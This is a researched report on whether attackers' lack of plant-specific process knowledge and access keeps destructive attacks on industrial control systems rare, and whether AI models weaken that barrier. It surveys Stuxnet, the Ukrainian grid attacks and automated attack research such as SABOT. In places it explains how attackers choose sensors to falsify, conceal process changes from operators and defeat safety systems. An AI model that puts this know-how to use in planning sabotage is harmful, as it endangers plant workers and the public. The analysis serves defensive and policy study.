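# Process knowledge and access as barriers to destructive attacks on industrial control systems, and whether AI lowers them

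## How control systems run a plant, and what it takes to damage one

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process, such as a power grid, a refinery or a waterworks. Attackers break into ordinary computer networks every day, and ransomware on office computers has forced many companies to halt production. Attacks through the control system itself are much rarer. Few are publicly known to have disrupted a physical process, and fewer still have broken any equipment. The best-known ones took months or years to prepare. Some analysts think these attacks are rare because attackers seldom understand the particular plant they are targeting and seldom reach its controllers. Others reply that people can teach this work and write software to do it, so the shortage of skilled attackers will not last. A third group thinks it matters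 more that few attackers want to wreck a plant and that engineers design plants to survive bad commands. AI models have recently made this debate more pressing because they might supply some of the missing skill.

### A tank and its controls

In a small town's water system, a pump fills a tank, water leaves through a pipe at the bottom, and a sensor measures the level. The tank stays at the right level through what the US standards agency NIST, in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), calls a control loop. The sensor sends its measurement to a controller, which compares it with a desired value, the set point, and sends a command to an actuator. Here the actuator is the switch that starts and stops the pump. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

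In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that does little besides control equipment. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, describes its work as a repeated scan in which the PLC reads the sensor values, runs its control logic on them together with stored values and operator settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. For example, the tank's logic might start the pump when the level falls below 40% and stop it at 80%. The PLC applies that rule on every scan for years.

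People can intervene in the control loop from two places. Operators watch the level on a screen called the human-machine interface, where they can also change a set point or control the pump manually. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to write the control logic and load it into the PLC. The workstation is valuable to an attacker because it usually holds the annotated version of the program and is authorized to replace the program on the PLC.

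The tank also has a high-level cut-off, a separate switch near the brim that stops the pump if water reaches it, whatever the PLC commands. In a hazardous plant, a safety instrumented system (or safety system) does this job, using its own sensors and controllers to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. According to NIST, engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically apart from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other, but some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in a single device.

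The accidental explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, shows what the cut-off is for. *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), describes a tank that was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 its level gauge stuck. The control room's alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded, and the staff usually relied on the alarms. The independent high-level switch should then have shut the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the installers had left the padlock off because they thought it was an anti-tamper device. Petrol began to spill at 05:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring over 40 people. An attacker trying to cause that explosion through the computers would have had to defeat both the gauge and the switch,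 or know that one of them was already broken.

All this equipment belongs to operational technology (OT), the networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT) such as email and billing. IT departments worry about stolen or corrupted data and can usually reboot a server when they need to. In OT, NIST puts human safety first and notes that operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and old devices may have no password protection or encryption. NIST therefore advises owners to separate the two networks and place a buffer zone between them, so that no traffic passes directly from the office to the plant. Complete isolation has become harder to maintain because managers want production figures and suppliers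 want remote access for repairs, and each of these connections gives attackers a possible way in.

### Why a break-in is not enough

An attacker who has crossed from the office network to the tank's PLC has access, which here means the ability to reach a controller and have it accept commands, whether through the network, stolen credentials or an insider. The tank may still be in no danger. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015), a study of attacks on a simulated chemical plant, notes that "breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system." Several things can still go wrong for the attacker.

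The command may not affect the process, because a PLC holds many stored values and only some of them control the pump. Others feed a display or a monthly report. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) studied this problem in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, using a small laboratory system built from commercial equipment. A copy of the control program from an engineer's computer included titles and comments that linked stored values to equipment such as a valve. A copy from the PLC itself could lack these and show only addresses. They found that no single device gave complete information about the process, and that matching stored values to physical equipment was among the most time-consuming parts of the work.

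Even a command sent to the right equipment may not have a lasting effect. If an attacker tells the pump to start while the tank is three-quarters full, the logic will stop it at 80% as usual, and on some controllers the next scan will overwrite the command before the pump has moved much water. Zhou and colleagues list both outcomes, the first as an irrelevant write and the second as an overwritten one, as well as writes that take effect but are too weak to keep the process in a bad state.

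Operators may notice and stop an attack that takes time to cause damage. The level in a tank rises at a rate equal to the net inflow divided by the tank's floor area. A tank with 50 square metres of floor and two metres of headroom takes an hour to overflow if 100 cubic metres an hour more flows in than out. In that hour, someone may look at the screen or hear an alarm and switch the pump off. An intruder in an office network can erase log files to cover the intrusion, but Green and colleagues point out that erasing logs does not hide a plant that is running abnormally. An attacker who needs time must also keep the operators from seeing what is happening, which requires understanding their screens and alarms as well as the pump.

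Finally, the attacker has to get past the plant's protection systems. Krotofil and colleagues give the example of an attacker who blindly tries to destroy a process by overheating a tank. The emergency shutdown and pressure relief valves will probably prevent the damage. An attack can still succeed if it does its damage in seconds and the shutdown comes minutes later. But the attacker needs engineering knowledge to tell which kinds of damage happen that quickly in a given plant. Some of that knowledge isn't in any diagram, so the attacker has to get it by taking measurements on the running process, and risks being noticed.

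In each of these cases, the attacker lacks process knowledge, an understanding of how one particular plant works and which changes to it would have which physical effects. Green and colleagues coined the term "process comprehension" for much the same thing. Process knowledge transfers poorly between sites. Krotofil and colleagues remark that ten chemical engineers asked to build a talcum powder plant might build ten very different ones, with different pumps, pipes and control loops.

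The tank example makes an attacker's task look easier than it often is, since almost anyone can guess how a tank works. *ICS-SimLab* (2025), a paper on simulated control systems, mentions a laboratory built around such a water tank, which other researchers criticised as too simple. But at a small waterworks, the operator screens may show a labelled picture of the pump with a button beside it, so an attacker could learn most of what they need from the screen. How much process knowledge an attack needs depends on the plant and on how much harm the attacker intends.

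In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-system security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) gives the standard account of how these difficulties combine. He analyzes the Stuxnet malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and divides an attack on physical equipment into three layers. In the IT layer, malware spreads through networks and operating systems. In the control system layer, the attacker manipulates the controllers, which must keep running but operate the equipment incorrectly. The damage happens in the physical layer, among valves, motors and vessels, and it requires a weakness there too. At Natanz, the weakness was the fragility of fast-spinning centrifuge rotors. A water tank with a good overflow drain has almost no such weakness, so even an attacker skilled in the first two layers could do little more than flood the surrounding ground and waste electricity.

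### Disruption and physical damage

These obstacles make physical damage much harder to achieve than disruption. Disruption is a temporary loss of service or production without lasting harm to equipment, as when the pump stops and the town has no water until someone restarts it. Physical damage is the destruction of equipment or lasting harm to it, or injury to people or the environment. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Assante and Lee (2015) judge that denying service is significantly easier than manipulating a process in a designed way. In the tank example, an attacker can stop the pump by disturbing the process in almost any way serious enough to trigger the cut-off. To burst a pipe, the attacker has to get past the cut-off and keep the process in a state its designers tried to prevent.

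Stuxnet is the leading case of physical damage. It reportedly destroyed centrifuges, and Langner's analysis of the code leaves little doubt that its makers meant it to. But Langner concedes that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the trouble visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause. A second case is an unnamed German steel mill. Schneier's *Hacking Attack Causes Physical Damage at German Steel Mill* relays a report that hackers interfered with the controls until a blast furnace could not shut down properly, causing "massive" but unspecified damage.

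The attacks on the Ukrainian power grid in 2015 and 2016 count as disruption. In the first, on 23 December 2015, roughly 230,000 customers lost power. In a conference programme announcing a talk on the case, SANS (2016) stressed that the malware enabled the attack but did not itself cause the outage. Triton, the 2017 attack on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, is harder to classify. Its result was disruption, because it shut the plant down, but it targeted the equipment that keeps a process upset from causing an explosion.

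The steel mill shows that the line between disruption and damage can depend on the plant. A water pump that loses its controls stops safely, but a blast furnace needs working controls to stop safely. An attacker at the mill might therefore cause damage while intending only disruption, or nothing very precise, so the damage there is weaker evidence of process knowledge than the damage at Natanz.

Some harm fits neither description well. Krotofil and colleagues describe attacks that spoil the product but leave the machinery intact. To illustrate the stakes, they quote paracetamol prices of 1 euro a kilogram at 98% purity and 8,205 euros at 100%. Under this report's definitions, a spoiled batch is disruption, however large the financial loss. Spoiling a batch may still require detailed process knowledge, because the attacker has to degrade the product without anyone noticing the cause.

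### The stages of preparation

Assante and Lee also give the most widely used account of how an attack unfolds. They adapted a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin and split it into two stages. Stage 1 resembles ordinary espionage. The attackers research the target, get into its network, secure their communications with the machines they have taken over, and move through the network collecting information, much of which may be on office computers. In Stage 2 they use that information to develop a capability for that specific plant, test it on similar or identical equipment, deliver it and carry out the attack. To cause significant effects, they may need to buy the same physical controllers as the plant's for testing. Most of the development and testing happens on the attackers' own premises, where the victim cannot see it, and can cause a long gap between the stages.

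Many campaigns never reach Stage 2. Assante and Lee give the example of Havex, malware that gathered data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years without, as far as they knew, leading to an attack. Its operators may have lacked the ability to go further, or they may not have wanted to, since, as Assante and Lee observe, spying is often more valuable to an attacker than destruction. Some attacks also don't need a full Stage 1. If the owner has connected a controller directly to the internet, the attacker can skip most of that work.

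Green and colleagues complain that this model compresses the large task of developing an attack into a single step and gives few details of how attackers get from reconnaissance to execution. For comparing cases, a division into four preparation stages works better:

- Gaining access runs from the first attempt at entry to the point where the attackers can reach the controllers they need.
- Learning the process is the work of finding out how the plant runs and what protects it. At the tank, that would mean discovering that the cut-off exists and does not depend on the PLC.
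- Building and testing the attack covers the writing of any special software and the trials on matching equipment.
- Waiting for a decision to act is the time during which attackers could strike and do not, for political, military or commercial reasons.

Assante and Lee's model has no separate stage for waiting, although they note that lasting access lets attackers act later if it suits their goals. Waiting should be counted separately here because it takes no skill. If a two-year campaign included eighteen months of waiting, its length is weak evidence of how hard the plant was to understand, and learning the process faster would not have shortened the wait.

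The stages overlap, and their order varies. Krotofil and colleagues expect attackers to return to earlier stages because they never know a process perfectly. A 2022 advisory from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency places intelligence-gathering and tool-building before the first entry. The trade publication Industrial Cyber quotes the advisory as saying that capable attackers take the steps "sometimes concurrently and repeatedly".

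Dates need similar care. Assante and Lee warn that industrial sites tend to keep little forensic evidence, so investigators often have to work backwards from the malware. Stuxnet came to wide notice in 2010, but the earliest estimates put the start of the campaign around 2006 or 2007. Langner reports that someone submitted a sample of an early version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and that no antivirus company understood it at the time. The sample shows that the code existed by then, but not how long its makers had already been working or how many of the following months they spent waiting.

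## The case that missing knowledge and access keep destructive attacks rare

Green and colleagues, who hold this view, accept that most industrial devices and communication protocols lack basic built-in security. They argue that attacks on control systems have a reputation for being both easy and impossible because people have different kinds of attack in mind. Even a novice who reaches a controller may be able to disturb a plant, but causing a chosen kind of harm without the operators noticing takes knowledge that few intruders have. An attacker without it, they write, is unlikely to achieve "more than obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

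### Piecing a plant together

Green and colleagues use the term "process comprehension" to cover both physical facts, like the size of a pump, and computing facts, like which stored value starts it. No single device holds all these facts, so an attacker has to combine several sources. The control program shows how the PLC runs the process and which safeguards it applies. The configuration of the operators' screens shows what staff would see during an attack. A historian, a server that stores past measurements, indicates which figures managers look at. Captured network traffic gives the plant's normal readings but may not show which pump or tank a number belongs to, so the attacker has to match it against another source. Piping diagrams show mechanical parts that no computer controls, such as check valves that let water flow only one way. The remaining sources are documents such as inspection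 routines, reporting procedures and manufacturers' figures for how long a pump can run dry before it breaks.

As an example, the three researchers planned an attack on a small laboratory system with two tanks. The attack would move water from the first tank into the second until the second overflowed, without anyone seeing the change. They worked out two versions, one that falsified messages on the network and one that interfered with the PLC's own inputs and outputs. Moving the water took only a few commands, and most of the effort went into finding every way somebody might notice and every safeguard that might intervene. The piping diagram, for instance, showed an extra level sensor on the first tank that reported straight to a remote alarm unit. An attacker who falsified the local screen but forgot that sensor could have alerted the remote operators. Tampering with the PLC falsified the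 readings on the local screen and in the historian together, but the attacker still had to deal with the extra sensor separately.

This is a small demonstration. The researchers used their own test system, assumed that the attacker was already inside the network, and reported no timings. The paper gives good reason to think that the work is necessary, but very little idea of whether it would take a stranger two days or two months. Some of its details favour the attacker. Many of the useful files sit on ordinary computers, where an intruder can copy them with ordinary hacking tools. The laboratory PLC also had only one active input of its type, so an attacker could find the level sensor without a diagram by watching which value changed, though this method would help much less in a refinery with thousands of inputs.

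Process knowledge transfers poorly between sites, so one successful attack need not lead to many. A ransomware gang can use a good tool on hundreds of companies, but a saboteur who has learned one waterworks has to start studying again at the next. Green and colleagues make an exception for attacks that only knock a common device offline, which might work wherever that device is installed. Such an attack would be disruptive rather than destructive, and operators might mistake it for one of their usual communication failures.

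### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, reached a similar conclusion in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) by looking at what states have gained from hacking. The paper treats hacking as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits flaws in a system and turns it against its owner. In the older form, a spy takes a job at a factory, damages the machinery and makes it look like an accident. Both depend on secrecy, because a victim who discovers the attack can arrest the spy, or delete the malware and repair the flaw that let it in.

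The attacker therefore has to balance speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has effects after it starts. Intensity combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are. Control is how far the attackers command the system they have entered and the effects they produce through it. Maschmeyer argues that improving one tends to worsen the other two. Attackers in a hurry do less reconnaissance, so they make mistakes or give themselves away. Those who want larger effects need deeper or wider access, and each extra machine they enter gives defenders another chance to discover them. Those who want to be sure of the result need longer to study the target, and may have to limit what they do to it. Process knowledge matters mainly for control, because hackers can command only the parts of a system they are familiar with. Maximizing both intensity and control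 slows an operation to what Maschmeyer calls "a glacial pace", giving the example of Stuxnet, which took five years to develop.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, all of which investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Months from start to effect | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | Few targets, high severity | Service back within 20 hours, before the vote |
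| Power grid, 2015 | 19 | Many targets, high severity | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 | Many targets, highest severity | Intended effect only partly achieved; power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya (self-spreading malware that destroys data), 2017 | 6 | Most targets, medium severity | Spread beyond its intended targets |
| BadRabbit (disruptive malware), 2017 | 12 | Few targets, low severity | Spread stayed under control |

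These five cases are stronger evidence than five cases would usually be because they come from Ukraine, where a lack of knowledge about the target should have hindered Russian attackers less than almost anywhere else. Russia is a leading cyber power, its spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants relied on Russian technology. Still, the first grid attack took more than a year and a half to prepare and left people without power for only six hours.

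Other entries in the table fit the theory less well. NotPetya took six months, had the widest effects of the five and was the only one to shift the balance of power measurably. Maschmeyer counts it as support because the malware spread further than intended, which is a loss of control, but that matters little to an attacker who does not care who else suffers. NotPetya destroyed data, not machinery, so it is no precedent for quick physical damage. The 31 months for the second grid attack and the 19 months for the first are counted from the same start, so only twelve months separate the two blackouts. Both totals also include any time the hackers spent waiting. Maschmeyer writes that they needed fourteen months to learn how to operate the power equipment, but the dates show only that fourteen months passed.

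Replying to a critic in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A government that wants to stop a particular refinery during a particular crisis would therefore have difficulty unless it began work years earlier. According to a Lawfare review, Maschmeyer's later book makes the stronger claim that hacking is often less effective than older methods of subversion.

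### What Stuxnet cost

If the work is slow and needs rare skills, it should also be expensive, which should favour rich states. Lindsay (2013), a political scientist, argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that any advantage went to the stronger side, contrary to a popular view that the internet favours weak countries and small groups. In Lindsay's view, Stuxnet showed that building a working weapon was so complex that attack was harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assumed.

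Lindsay and Kello then debated the point in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Lindsay cited a report that the Bush administration had authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum excluded the infrastructure, expertise and experience that agencies such as the NSA, the CIA and Israel's Mossad had already paid for, which a small group could not easily buy. Lindsay also took the attack's restraint as a sign of difficulty. It only reduced the plant's efficiency when it might have caused a catastrophic breakdown, which suggests that its planners worried about discovery.

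*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) defines the balance between attack and defence by what an operation is worth to each side, minus what it costs that side. In ordinary networks, complexity helps the attacker somewhat, because a large system has more flaws than its defenders can find and repair. Complexity helps less when the target is a machine, because the attacker must also understand the machine. Much of that knowledge is tacit, shared among engineers but never written down, so an attacker needs human spies, which is expensive and risky. Slayton cites the methods for controlling pressure in Iran's centrifuges as an example of knowledge that is not generally stored on computers. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed Iran's programme by less than three months.

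Published estimates of Stuxnet's cost differ by a factor of a hundred. Langner put development at about $10 million, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) repeats a $1 billion figure from the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant. Lindsay's estimate of $300 million covers several covert projects. Part of the gap presumably comes from what people counted, since writing the code costs much less than running spies and testing on real equipment. A rich criminal gang could raise $10 million, but only governments could afford $1 billion. The benefit is also disputed. Langner thought the attack had set Iran back two years.

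Langner also estimated that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack, according to Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013). This estimate may be more useful than these totals. If it is roughly right, concealment is as demanding as Green and colleagues say, and an attacker who did not mind discovery could have saved much of the money.

Stuxnet may be a poor guide to what other attacks would cost. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Slayton's work, Valeriano (2017) called Stuxnet a likely outlier and described its target, Natanz, as hardened and isolated. A small waterworks would presumably cost much less to attack. Lindsay's view has also shifted. A notice for a later Lindsay talk at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, describes Stuxnet as one thread in a series of campaigns over two decades, which makes its individual cost harder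 to estimate.

Kello doubted that the rarity of destructive attacks shows they are difficult. When people ask where all the catastrophic cyberattacks are, Kello answers, "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" States may hold back because they fear retaliation, and we can't determine from the number of attacks whether states are unable to attack or choose not to. Slayton does not claim that cost makes anyone safe. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent on attacking or defending it, and a determined adversary may be willing to pay again.

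### Clumsy attempts in 2026

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarizes a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, ransomware and other familiar methods, and only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky's researchers wrote that many modern attempts on industrial automation "appear either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security adds its own explanation, that many people want to destroy a plant but few attackers have spent the years in an industry needed to learn how.

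The incidents only partly support that explanation. Help Net Security contrasts an intruder who destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food plant with malware, aimed at Israeli waterworks, that deleted itself before doing anything. On this reading, the intruder understood refrigeration and the malware's developers did not understand water treatment. Yet the malware deleted itself because of a programming mistake, a logic error in its check for targets. Its sabotage function was also largely unwritten, and that does look like ignorance of the plant. The article infers the intruder's knowledge from the damage at the food plant, but someone who forced valves open just to see what happened might have caused the same damage. The German steel mill attack also leaves that possibility open. And two of Kaspersky's three adjectives, timid and lazy, describe attackers who may have known what to do.

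### From a model's knowledge to a wrecked plant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made a related argument about AI in general. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they say that no one can judge a model safe or unsafe by examining the model alone, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it and where. In their phishing example, an attacker has a model write a polite business email and then adds a malicious link. The model has no access to the link, and the text itself may be innocent. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, such as in email filters that can check the link. They maintain this conclusion in their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

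Neither essay concentrates on industrial sabotage, but their reasoning applies to it. An explanation of what happens when a pump runs dry could help an engineer maintain it or an intruder plan an attack. The downstream barriers would be the separation between office and plant networks, the safety system, and staff who can run the equipment by hand. Green and colleagues think that the attacker lacks information, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if a model could provide complete information about a plant, as long as the attacker could not reach the controllers or the safety system stopped the damage. Their argument is weaker where owners have not put those barriers in place. Help Net Security reports that attackers have used the manufacturer's own software to connect to exposed controllers in American water and energy systems.

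A model's knowledge of process engineering leads to a destroyed plant only if several further things are true:

1. The model's general knowledge yields correct conclusions about this plant, with its own equipment, wiring and settings.
2. The attacker can reach the controllers and have them accept commands.
3. The attacker can build an attack that works, and test it if necessary, before anyone notices.
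4. The plant has a physical weakness that the attack can exploit before the protection systems or the staff step in.
5. Somebody who can do all this wants to.
6. The attacker could not have managed as well with a textbook or a hired engineer. Otherwise the model has provided no uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can do with a model over what the same attacker could do without one.

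Anyone who accepts the argument of Green and colleagues or of Slayton will reject the first premise, that general knowledge turns into knowledge of a particular plant. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument bears on the premises about reaching the controllers and getting past the plant's protection. These two lines of argument are independent, so someone who accepts both has two reasons to expect that better models will not lead to many more destroyed plants.

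AI is more likely to weaken the knowledge barrier than the access barrier, because a language model might supply the missing information. Green and colleagues say that an attacker would ideally start with a grasp of engineering in the target's industry. Attackers used to have to find an engineer for this, but a model now offers some of that knowledge for every industry. Those who think missing knowledge and access keep destructive attacks rare reply that the facts that matter are specific to each plant. They argue that no training set contains details such as a particular waterworks' wiring or alarm settings, because nobody publishes them.

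Kaspersky's researchers see one gap in this reply. According to Help Net Security, they think industrial firms are asking public AI models about their OT problems, and that the knowledge accumulating there will eventually help attackers. The gap is probably small, because whether a firm's questions enter the training data depends on the provider's terms, and an outsider would struggle to retrieve or recognize a stray fragment about one valve.

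A more serious problem is that a model can read the files an intruder has copied, even if its training data included nothing about the plant. Most of the sources that Green and colleagues list are files, and much of the work they describe is matching one file against another, which language models do quickly and cheaply. An intruder with months of access to a company's office network may already have the diagrams and control programs and lack only someone who can make sense of them.

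The reply is stronger for facts that no file contains. These include the tacit knowledge that Slayton describes and the measurements that, as Krotofil and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can get only from the running process. A plant also gives slower feedback than a computer network. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects in the cyber domain, which is digital throughout and so has a tight feedback loop between training a model and using it. A program can test an idea against a copy of some software thousands of times in a night, but a trial on a real chemical process takes as long as the chemistry takes, and the operators may notice it.

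Attacks vary greatly in how much they depend on unwritten facts. Slayton attributes much of the difficulty and most of the expense of the Natanz attack to such facts. They hardly mattered in the two-tank laboratory, because configuration files, a piping diagram, captured traffic and some experiments on the alarm unit were enough to plan the whole attack.

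## The case that attack engineering can be taught and automated

Langner agrees that Stuxnet fitted only one plant, but argued in 2013 that its makers had used a general method. They looked for a physical weakness in the plant, asked which control system could exploit it, and only then turned to the computers. Langner wrote that this method can be "taught in school and can ultimately be implemented in algorithms", and that expecting Stuxnet to remain a one-off was as naive as expecting the first botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to be the last. If Langner is right, attackers will lack the necessary skill only until someone writes a textbook and software for the method.

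### Why a copy could be cheaper

Langner concedes that Stuxnet took the resources of a state. Its makers needed spies, a way into the plant and, most of all, somewhere to test the attacks. Langner concludes that they must have had a working set of centrifuges running on real uranium gas, because the attacks affect empty centrifuges quite differently. Criminals and terrorists could not build such a test system, but Langner expected most copycats to avoid the problem by choosing easier targets.

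Those targets have more in common with each other than Natanz had with any other plant. Power stations, substations and chemical works run on control systems from a few suppliers, often in similar or even identical configurations. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a market report in which ten companies held 67% of the world market for factory automation. An engineer who knows the control system at one power station can therefore use most of that knowledge at another with the same product. Langner thought this was obvious from job advertisements. He also thought that attackers could hire these engineers, who work unpleasant shifts for fairly low pay, and that this would work much better than teaching hackers how plants operate.

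Software could spread the skill further. Designing a new technique takes an expert, but programmers can then package it in a tool that people with much less training can use. The techniques should also stay useful for years. Stuxnet's makers took over the controllers through legitimate product features, which a supplier can't quickly patch out the way it could fix a programming error.

Besides skipping concealment, copycats could attack many similar sites at once and accept that some attempts would fail. Losing one substation hardly affects a grid, but losing several together might start a cascade of failures. This is Langner's best reply to the argument that process knowledge transfers poorly, because an attacker who needs only some attempts to work can tolerate gaps in that knowledge. But a blackout is disruption rather than destruction, and the attacker would need access to all those substations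 at the same time.

Langner's research gives some support to both sides. Langner had assumed that the design of Natanz was secret, then found that Iranian television had broadcast footage of the plant floor and the operators' screens. From the footage, Langner's team worked out much of the piping, valves and instruments. They had already studied the malware, so they had a good idea of what to look for. Yet Langner writes that the attackers needed deep knowledge of the plant's design and operation, which they could not have got just by analysing its network traffic and computer configurations.

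### Automation before language models

McLaughlin's *On Dynamic Malware Payloads Aimed at Programmable Logic Controllers* (2011), published two years before Langner's paper, disputed the common opinion that automated attacks on controllers are impractical without prior knowledge of the plant. A control program contains rules that keep the equipment out of unsafe states, so malware that could read the program would have a partial description of those states. A few skilled programmers could then write general-purpose malware and pass it to insiders or novices who understood neither the controller nor the process. The paper is mostly a plan, with traffic lights as its worked example. McLaughlin listed several unsolved problems, including how to tell which equipment each stored value controls, and acknowledged that for some plants the malware would find too little information to build an attack.

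McLaughlin and McDaniel (2012) presented SABOT, a prototype program that automated the matching of stored values to equipment, the slow work that Green and colleagues later described. The attacker described in general terms how the plant behaved, for example that pressing the start button opens a certain valve. SABOT then searched the control program for values that behaved the same way.

The SABOT prototype solved only part of an attacker's problem. McLaughlin and McDaniel assumed that the attacker could already reach the controller, read its program and replace it. They also assumed that the attacker understood how the plant behaved, and wrote that SABOT was not for people who lacked that understanding. The prototype worked with on/off signals and timers, which suits a bottling line better than a refinery, where controllers adjust many valves by degrees.

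The researchers tested SABOT on control programs for five small systems: a container-filling line, a motor, a set of traffic lights, a tank for neutralizing acidity, and a stretch of railway with two switches. When the attacker's description was complete, SABOT matched every device in all five. The researchers then added features that the description left out, such as an emergency-stop button, a panel of indicator lights or a second copy of the process. SABOT still matched every device in three of the systems, but it failed completely on the traffic lights and the tank when the stop button was added. After the researchers rewrote the descriptions to allow for such a button and had SABOT separate independent processes before matching, it matched every device in four systems. It still made errors on the tank. In one version, it could not distinguish a valve from an indicator light that came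 on at the same moment. Every run took less than two minutes.

These results show that a computer can do one tedious part of the work very quickly. They provide little evidence about damage, because McLaughlin and McDaniel checked whether SABOT had identified the right devices but did not test what would happen to a physical plant. They considered most of their systems more complex than Stuxnet's target, but the target they meant was a bank of identical motor drives, which was the target of the simpler of Stuxnet's two attacks. Langner later judged the other attack, on the centrifuges' protection system, to be about ten times as complex.

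Six years after SABOT, Keliris and Maniatakos (2018) still described the automatic reverse engineering of controller programs as an open problem, mainly because manufacturers use their own proprietary software to produce these programs. They proposed a method for it and called such automation a "double-edged sword" because it could help both people investigating an attack and people preparing one.

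SABOT's user had to understand the plant. In *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) set out to challenge the claim that an attacker needs such detailed knowledge. Their attacker has only an abstract diagram that shows which sensors and set points feed which control functions, but not whether a sensor measures temperature or pressure. The attacker can falsify one sensor, has one attempt, and wants to shut the plant down before anyone reacts. The researchers assumed the attacker could already falsify the sensor and did not study how an attacker would gain that ability.

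The researchers tested their method for choosing which sensor to falsify in 748 simulations of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a chemical process that has been a standard test problem since 1993. They used two published designs for the plant's control system and counted a sensor as near-optimal if it was among the three that caused the fastest shutdowns. In the first design, which had 16 sensors, the method picked one that was near-optimal in every set of tests. Replacing its reading with a fixed value stopped the plant in about 11 minutes. In the second design, the method narrowed ten sensors to three, and the attacker would choose among those at random. In one set of tests only one of the three was near-optimal, so the attacker had a 33% chance of choosing a near-optimal sensor, against 30% when choosing at random from all ten. The method still had some value there, because all three of its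 candidates eventually shut the plant down, while three of the full ten did not.

Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues conclude that attacks on control systems are easier to prepare than people had thought. Their evidence supports this for disruption, although lack of process knowledge was not much of a barrier to begin with. In the fixed-value tests on the first design, 15 of the 16 sensors caused a shutdown within ten hours, so an attacker choosing at random would probably have succeeded too. A random choice would have taken more than two and a half hours on average, giving staff much longer to notice than an informed choice would. The study shows much less about physical damage, because the simulation ended when the plant crossed a safety limit and shut down. A saboteur who wanted to break something would have to prevent that shutdown.

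The same researchers also showed that software can draw such a diagram. They recorded network traffic for seven weeks in more than 20 buildings at the University of Twente and automatically mapped 4,771 elements of the heating, ventilation and other building controls. A map like this shows how the controls connect but not what would break. The mapping also depended on an unusually informative communication protocol, common in hospitals and airports, that labels the parts of each control loop.

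### Better attackers or more attackers

Cary and Cebul forecast in 2020 that machine learning would "make the good attackers better" but do little for weak ones. They expected skilled groups to train a model of a target plant on stolen operating records and rehearse attacks on the model. They describe an experiment in which researchers modelled a water-treatment test plant using only its historian's data. The model helped the researchers find 27 ways to overflow a simulated tank, and further tests showed that such attacks also worked on the physical test plant. However, the test plant had none of the mechanical protection that might save a real one.

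They argued that a weak group could not do this because it would still have to steal the data, write software for unfamiliar industrial protocols and place it correctly in the network. It would also need people who understood machine learning, so the technique would add to the skills required. They expected strong groups to fail less often, prepare faster and conceal their attacks better, and thought that more reliable attacks might tempt governments to attack more often.

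Their distinction matters for measuring uplift because the result depends on whose abilities the model is supposed to increase. According to Cary and Cebul, in 2019 the security company Dragos was tracking eleven groups that targeted industrial systems. If AI halved those groups' preparation time, there might be more attacks, but from the same organisations, most of which presumably weigh the risk of retaliation. If AI instead brought an ordinary ransomware gang up to their level, the number of possible attackers would grow greatly, and some of the newcomers would have less to lose. Detecting these two kinds of uplift requires separate trials, with experts for the first and novices for the second. Langner's prediction about easy-to-use tools concerns novices, so evidence that AI helps experts would support only part of it.

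The CSET forecast rested partly on attackers having to build and train their own models, which is no longer necessary now that anyone can question a language model in plain English. This ease of use does not by itself remove the other obstacles, such as stealing the data and placing software in the right part of the network. PLCBench and similar tests are meant to measure how many of these obstacles a model can now help with.

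### What a toolkit carries from one plant to the next

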